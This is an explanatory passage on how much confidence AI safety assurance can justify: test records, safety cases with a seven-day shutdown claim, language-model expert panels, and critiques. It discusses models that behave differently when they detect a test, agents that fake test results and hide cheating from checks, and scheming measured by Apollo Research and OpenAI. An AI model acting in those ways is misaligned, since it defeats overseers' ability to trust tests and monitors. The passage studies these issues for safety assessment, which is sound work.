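Operational testing assumes that demands come from a stable profile. Even for a filter, requests may not arrive in realistic proportions, because some users are trying to defeat it. An attacker searches for a request that works and then repeats it. In the example of the reworded request, 1,000 attempts have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of producing a harmful answer with the original wording, and about a 75 percent chance with the worst rewording.

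One repair is to treat a whole attack as the demand. The assessor recruits skilled attackers, gives each the same time and tools, and records whether they succeed. If 30 independent attacks all fail, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10 percent on the chance of success, at 95 percent confidence. This limit concerns the right event, the success of an attack, but it is a weak claim for the effort and applies only to attackers like those recruited. A newly published method of attack could also make the record irrelevant.

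A model may also act differently when it detects a test. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴, but gives a 1 percent probability that the model will pass every test and still exceed the claimed bound of 10⁻³ in use. As with clustered failures, confidence in the claim then peaks at about 98 percent and falls with further testing, because such a model would also produce a long clean record.

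To reduce this doubt, the assessor needs evidence gathered in a way the model could not anticipate. One option is to check a random sample of real conversations, since the model is in use and not under test. This works for failures that reviewers can recognise afterwards and that do little damage in the meantime. It cannot establish in advance that a model will not cause a catastrophe, and it would also fail if the model concealed its behaviour from reviewers.

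### New versions and frequent failures

Developers replace models often, which cuts short the record of each version. A reactor's protection software, by contrast, may run unchanged for years.

A model can build up a large operating record even if its developer replaces it after two weeks. At a million conversations a day, it completes 14 million in that time. If all were independent and free of failures, they would support an upper bound of about 3 in 10 million on the probability of failure per conversation, with 99 percent confidence. But somebody has to judge all 14 million conversations, and some harms take longer than two weeks to appear. Bad medical advice, for example, may injure someone months later.

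A developer can try to apply the old model's record to the new one, as with the updated car, but would need good evidence that the new model is no worse. Retraining can change behaviour in unintended ways, and a new model may have abilities that its predecessor lacked. The developer could rerun the old tests on the new model, which takes few resources, and release it to a small share of users first. Neither step helps much with failures that only the new model can produce.

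In other cases, the record contains too many failures for these methods to be of much use. Suppose one AI agent cheats on 1 percent of its tasks, for example by faking a test result, and another cheats on 60 percent. Even the first would cheat about 46 times in 4,603 tasks on average. An assessor who saw either record could reject a claim that the agent cheats on at most 1 in 1,000 tasks without using a conservative prior.

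If some failures are unavoidable, the claim has to allow for them. Salako and Muhammad (2025) outline a version of CBI that predicts the chance that future failures will not exceed a chosen number, for less critical uses where an occasional failure is acceptable. This version might suit claims about cheating that wastes an hour of a programmer's time.

For more serious failures, the developer can add an independent check and make the safety claim about the agent and the check together. If the check catches 99 percent of cheating, a cheating rate of 1 percent falls to 0.01 percent, which is well within 1 in 1,000, but a rate of 60 percent falls only to 0.6 percent, which is not. As with two protection channels at a reactor, multiplying the rates is valid only if the check works as well on the cheating that actually occurs as on cheating in general. That condition would fail if the agent hid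 its cheating, because the cases hardest to catch would then be the most common.

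## Confidence in safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models. For most of the serious harms they might cause, such as helping someone attack a power grid, nobody has a test record from which to calculate a failure probability. Some developers and researchers have turned to safety cases instead. In February 2025 Steve Barrett, Philip Fox and four co-authors published *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, a paper on how far a reader can trust a safety case.

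They started from a template that Goemans and colleagues published in 2024. It sets out an inability argument, which claims that a model lacks the ability to cause a particular harm. The harm here is cyber misuse, in which attackers use the model to do damage they could not otherwise do.

### Taking a model offline within seven days

The template's top claim is that deploying the model does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. One subclaim covers conventional attacks, and developers can support it by testing whether the model has the skills to help with them. Another covers novel attacks, which developers cannot test for in advance, so the template relies on detecting and responding to them after release.

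Barrett, Fox and colleagues expanded this part with invented details. In their version, the developer needs at most seven days to detect a novel attack and take the model offline. A companion claim says that such an attack would cause no more than $1 billion of damage in seven days, because no earlier novel attack had cost more than that in the week after its detection. (That record leaves out damage done before anyone noticed the attack.)

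The seven-day claim has three subclaims, each of which rests on evidence and a sideclaim. For the shutdown, the evidence is a successful rehearsal, and the sideclaim is that the rehearsal was representative of real conditions.

| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in the sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every novel attack within 1 day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
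| The developer updates the safety case within 5 days of detection | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The developer takes the model offline within 1 day of the top claim becoming false | 80% | 70% | 56% |

A seventh component is that these activities follow one another without delay, which is held with 80 percent confidence. Multiplying all seven figures gives 17 percent confidence in the seven-day claim. The doubts add up to 150 percent, so the more cautious sum-of-doubts method gives zero confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby quote about 22 percent for the same example because they leave out the seventh component.

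The inputs are illustrative, so the 17 percent is not an estimate for any real developer. Barrett, Fox and colleagues learned more by calculating how confident an assessor would have to be in each of the seven components, if all were equal, to reach 95 percent overall. Both methods give about 99.3 percent. A case with 100 components would need about 99.95 percent confidence in each.

It is hard to justify 99.3 percent confidence that a shutdown would succeed. With a uniform prior, an assessor would need to see about 140 realistic shutdowns succeed in a row to be that confident in the next one. A few rehearsals are far fewer than that, and they do not show what executives would do when a real shutdown would cost them a lot of money.

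### Whether the method makes the figure too low

Barrett, Fox and colleagues suspected that their methods were too pessimistic. Multiplying the figures for the subclaims assumes that the subclaims are independent, which they may not be, since one team and one budget might support the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown. In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby re-examined the example and concluded that the product is exact even if the stages are dependent, provided that each figure assumes the earlier stages succeeded. The subclaims already have this conditional form, since the five days for revision start at detection. On this reading the low result follows from the inputs rather than from the multiplication, and someone who believes those inputs should also believe that the developer will probably miss at least one of its deadlines.

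However, the assessor must supply conditional figures, meaning the probability that each stage succeeds given that the earlier ones did. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that the response team is well run. A well-run team has a 95 percent chance of meeting each deadline, and a badly run team has a 20 percent chance. Each stage then has an 80 percent chance of success overall. Multiplying these three separate estimates gives 51 percent, but the true chance that the team meets all three deadlines is 69 percent, because a team that detects an attack on time is probably well run and therefore likely to meet the later deadlines too.

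The product can also understate confidence in the seven-day claim itself, because the team can miss one deadline and make up the time later. Suppose detection takes one day with probability 60 percent and two days otherwise, revision is equally likely to take four days or five, and removal always takes one. The team meets all three deadlines 60 percent of the time, but it finishes within seven days 80 percent of the time. A developer could avoid this underestimate by rehearsing the whole response and making a claim about the total time.

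### Language models as the panel of experts

Somebody has to supply the probabilities at the bottom of an argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues had no human experts available, so they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see how the rest of the group answered, and revise. They used language models as the experts:

1. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, receive prompts that assign them one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst.
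2. Each copy gives a probability for the event in question.
3. If the standard deviation of the answers is below 10 percentage points, the procedure stops.
4. Otherwise each copy receives the group's statistics and the individual answers, and gives a new estimate. This continues for up to five rounds.
5. The final figure is a weighted average, in which the copies whose answers varied least between rounds count most.

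The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to a high value so that the answers would differ.

To validate the procedure, they tested it on 100 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, all of which had appeared after the model's training data ended. The panel gave less extreme probabilities than the Metaculus forecasters and had the better calibration score. It also tended to disagree more on questions it got wrong, although this result fell just short of statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.053).

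Good calibration means that events given a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time, but it does not require much knowledge. If 40 of 100 events happened, a forecaster who answered "40 percent" every time would be perfectly calibrated without indicating which events were more likely. A fairer test would also reward forecasters for giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that did not.

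The researchers then asked the panel about eight defeaters from the template, and repeated the whole procedure ten times.

| Defeater | Estimated probability that it is right | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 |
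| Developers have incentives not to shut down | 67% | 6 |
| Evaluators bias the tasks under pressure | 66% | 4 |
| Developers cannot see how others enhance the model | 62% | 7 |
| The model schemes and gets round fine-tuning | 19% | 5 |

Barrett, Fox and colleagues value the procedure's reproducibility, since a regulator could rerun it and get nearly the same figures. But the 50 "experts" are copies of one model, and averaging cannot remove an error they all share. Suppose each copy's answer contains a shared error of typically 15 percentage points and an individual error of 10. Averaging 50 copies cuts the individual error to about 1.4 points but does not reduce the shared error. Repeated runs would then agree closely and still be off by about 15 points.

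The results give some reason to suspect this. Seven different doubts received estimates between 62 and 73 percent, which may reflect how the model responds to a plausible-sounding worry more than the worries themselves. The weighting does not help, because it gives a copy that repeats a wrong answer in every round more weight than one that corrects itself. Researchers could check the Metaculus forecasts because those questions resolve within months, but nobody has a comparable record for questions such as whether a company would switch off its main product.

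Barrett, Fox and colleagues expected human experts to continue doing this work for now, perhaps with help from models. Newer models are much more capable than GPT-4o-mini, but a panel made from any single model has the same weakness. A developer would also need to avoid asking a model to judge the safety case for itself or a closely related model.

### Which doubts to investigate first

A large case may have dozens of open defeaters, and under Assurance 2.0 the top claim has no support until someone has dealt with all of them. The order still matters, because a developer wants to find a fatal problem before spending months on small ones. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest starting with defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument. Next come those that would force the largest changes to the system or the case, since such changes can make earlier work useless. They rank the rest by a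 score:

(probability that the defeater is right + gain in confidence if it is refuted) / effort to resolve it

Each term can also have a weight. In the seven-day example, one defeater is that past attacks have gone undetected for weeks, and another is that executives under pressure might ignore the shutdown protocol.

| | Attacks go undetected | Protocol ignored |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it is right | 0.75 | 0.65 |
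| Gain in confidence if refuted | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Effort | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Score | 1.38 | 0.85 |

The developer would therefore look into detection first. But the gains are about ten times smaller than the probabilities, so with equal weights they hardly affect the score. For the same effort, a defeater with a 70 percent chance of being right would come before one with a 50 percent chance, even if refuting the first would barely raise confidence and refuting the second would raise it by 15 points. Multiplying the probability by the gain would avoid this. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend checking how much the order depends on the weights, and note that the score assumes the defeaters are independent. One evaluation may settle several at once.

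They also want outsiders to look for defeaters, because a developer has a motive to find its own product safe. For example, a team might unconsciously choose test tasks that are unlikely to reveal a dangerous skill. They cite a review of a missile defence system in which external assessors found a risk of inadvertent launch. A reviewer credited the discovery partly to the fact that the assessors had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

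### When the threat is new

Assurance 2.0 groups the doubts left at the end of a review by whether they concern the case's logic, its evidence, or steps that are logically valid but unsound in the circumstances. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tentatively propose a further category, contextual doubt, for doubts about factors outside the developer's control that affect safety. For example, a new tool on the criminal market could make a harmless model useful to attackers, even if the model had not changed and the tests were sound.

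Engineers who design driverless cars list the conditions in which the car may drive. A frontier AI developer could likewise state the conditions its safety case assumes and watch for changes. This would only partly help, because a car can be designed not to start in snow, but a developer cannot stop attackers from inventing new attacks.

This leads to a circular problem in the seven-day case. The developer relies on monitoring because it cannot assess novel attacks beforehand, but some doubt remains about whether the monitors would notice an attack unlike any before it. Assurance 2.0 allows the developer to accept that doubt only after assessing its risk, which requires estimating how likely such attacks are and how much harm they would do, and the developer could not make that estimate to begin with. Barrett, Fox and colleagues think the same problem will arise for other harms, and suggest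 putting more emphasis on resilience, meaning the ability to limit damage and recover whatever the cause.

Experiments could still reduce some of the doubt. A developer could hire an outside team to invent new attacks, run them without warning, and count how many the monitors detect within a day. If the monitors detected all of about 430 attacks, the developer could say with 95 percent confidence that they miss fewer than 0.7 percent of such attacks. This would replace a guess about detection with a measurement, though only for the kinds of attack that team could think of.

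### Criticism from safety engineers

Several critics think that frontier AI safety cases have problems that no calculation of confidence could repair. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) compare AI assurance with aircraft assurance, where confidence in software comes mainly from a detailed understanding of how it works. Nobody understands a large learned model that well, so assessors fall back on random testing, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and robustness checks. Bloomfield and Rushby think these methods give "very low confidence". They also find that AI evaluation lacks the theories needed to infer useful claims, such as claims about harm in the world, from measurements such as a score on a set of tasks.

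Bloomfield and Rushby's other main worry is that developers may be confident about the wrong thing. They trace software-related accidents in modern aircraft to requirements that overlooked a hazard, and none to software that failed to meet its specification. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. A general-purpose model has no fixed setting in which to look for hazards, so they suggest working through a range of representative applications in detail, including everyday ones whose small harms could add up.

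They recommend placing a guard around the model, which is a simpler component that checks the model's outputs and that engineers can assure by conventional means. Much of the safety argument then depends on the guard. This works where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A second, different model could also check the outputs and would probably make the system safer, but it would add less to confidence because nobody can say how often both models would fail together.

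They also prefer arguments from design to arguments from probability where both are possible. A civil reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not contain the right material, and this convinces people more than any calculation that an explosion is unlikely. Similarly, an argument that a model has no connection to a plant's controls is stronger than a long record of the model not operating them.

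Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that developers write these cases too late. In established industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and maintain it until they retire the system. Most frontier AI cases instead justify releasing a model that has already been trained. Feakins and colleagues say that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions made throughout its design, with tests as one step among many. In their view, no other safety-critical industry would accept a case based only on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour and found none.

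This criticism matters for confidence as well as for safety. In conservative Bayesian inference, the prior belief that makes a short test record useful comes largely from how engineers designed and checked the system. A developer with no such evidence from training has to rely on tests alone, and there are far too few of them to support confidence about rare harms.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise the claim about novel cyberattacks, because the published template supports it with evidence but no argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues had already supplied a possible argument when they added the seven-day response. Because they made the reasoning explicit, readers could see that it depended on executives' willingness to switch off a product.

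Within AI safety, Ryan Greenblatt has objected that safety cases harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a good safety case is to collect evidence about risks during development. They agree that a case written afterwards can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision already made. Their remedy is ordinary risk management, which means listing the hazards, removing or reducing each one, recording what was done, and having a named person accept the remaining risk.

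### What a number can still do

Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from safety engineering to struggle with frontier AI, because the field is so uncertain and the models do not behave deterministically. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, likewise find no stable scientific consensus on which to base risk management, because the technology changes so quickly. On this view, a confidence figure such as 95 percent would mislead people by implying that it had been measured.

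Barrett, Fox and colleagues, who calculated the figures, also conclude that nobody should treat the result as a trusted level of confidence in a whole case. They consider it more useful for comparing versions of an argument and asking what would happen if one part changed. They suggest that a more realistic goal is for developers and regulators to reach a detailed shared understanding of the risks and of the work done to reduce them.

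In the seven-day example, even perfect monitoring would leave confidence in the claim at only 36 percent, because of the doubts about revision, removal and delay. Raising confidence in revision to 90 percent and in removal to 70 percent would increase that maximum to about 50 percent. A developer who planned to spend its whole budget on better monitoring could learn from this comparison that the plan would fail, even without trusting any of the figures to be accurate to within ten points.

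Another reply is to include the probability in the claim. A developer could replace "no unacceptable cyber risk" with "the probability of cyber misuse causing more than $10 billion of harm in a year is at most 1 percent". Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest this form but leave the figures open. The assessor could be more confident in the new claim because it is weaker, but the developer would have to explain in the argument where the 1 percent came from. The claim would also be precise enough for a critic to challenge.

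A stated probability is especially important for the largest harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that if risk is probability multiplied by severity, and human extinction counts as infinitely severe, even a negligible probability gives an infinite risk. Only certainty could then justify a release. British regulation avoids this problem in other industries by requiring operators to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, but somebody still has to judge what probability of catastrophe is tolerable and how sure the developer must be that the model stays below it.

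Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose showing executive decision-makers a chart that separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the agreement among independent reviewers and the calculated confidence. A case could score well on the first three and poorly on calculated confidence, which should prompt questions. They also advise stating the chance of harm rather than the chance of safety, because people accept a risk more readily when they hear that things will go well 90 percent of the time.

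### What developers publish

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute has had a research programme on them since 2024. According to Feakins and colleagues, the great majority of analyses in this literature are qualitative. They compare the levels set in the frameworks, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, to the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. However, a safety integrity level specifies a range of failure probabilities, so an assessor can be 99 percent confident, for example, that a protection system's probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 1,000. The AI levels describe capabilities that call for safeguards and don't provide a comparable figure.

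Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, in which a training method reduced the rate of scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. Scheming means that a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. These rates were measured in tests. To use the lower rate in a safety case, an assessor would also need to know how confident to be that it holds in real use, where the incentives to scheme may be stronger or the model may be less likely to classify its situation as a test.

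DeepMind has argued in a published safety case that a model cannot scheme successfully. Stephen Barrett led an outside review of it, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). The reviewers first read the case independently and noted their concerns, then checked its scope and logic. Some then searched for counterarguments while others weighed the evidence that the model lacked stealth (the ability to act unnoticed) and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances). To weigh it, they used confirmation theory, which measures how well evidence distinguishes a true claim from a false one.

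Suppose, for illustration, that an assessor is 90 percent sure that a model cannot scheme, and the model then fails a test of the skills scheming would require. A model without those skills would fail 99 percent of the time. If a model with them would fail only 5 percent of the time, the assessor's confidence rises to 99.4 percent. But if it would fail half the time, because the test is a poor substitute for the real task or the model hides what it can do, confidence rises only to 94.7 percent. The test result is the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from the published score alone which figure is right.

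Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, considered the risk of scheming from the customer's side, using the example of an imaginary robotics company deciding whether to let an AI coding agent write software for robots that work beside people. They found that such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the model, which it could include in its own safety case. Frontier developers do not currently make these available, so the customer has to judge a component that its maker knows far more about.

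The researchers' main concern is that nobody may understand a safety case. Developers work under time pressure, and AI can now write a coherent-looking case whose reasoning no human has worked through. The researchers propose that the person who decides on a release should sign a short case about their own understanding. In it, the signer would have to show that they can explain the argument, reason with it, predict what would follow from a change, challenge it and revise it, and would list what they do not understand. The researchers designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on anyone.

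There is also no common standard for such a decision-maker to apply. In 2025 Barrett, Fox and colleagues knew of no guidelines on how frontier developers should assess confidence, and Assurance 2.0 lets its users set the required level of confidence. In 2026 Feakins and colleagues found that frontier AI still lacked the established regulations and standards that engineers in other industries use to derive specific safety requirements. Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose models and address narrow systems. Britain's nuclear inspectors can read "conservative" as 95 to 99 percent confidence because their guide defines it that way. Frontier AI has no similar convention, so two developers who both call their models acceptably safe can mean very different things.
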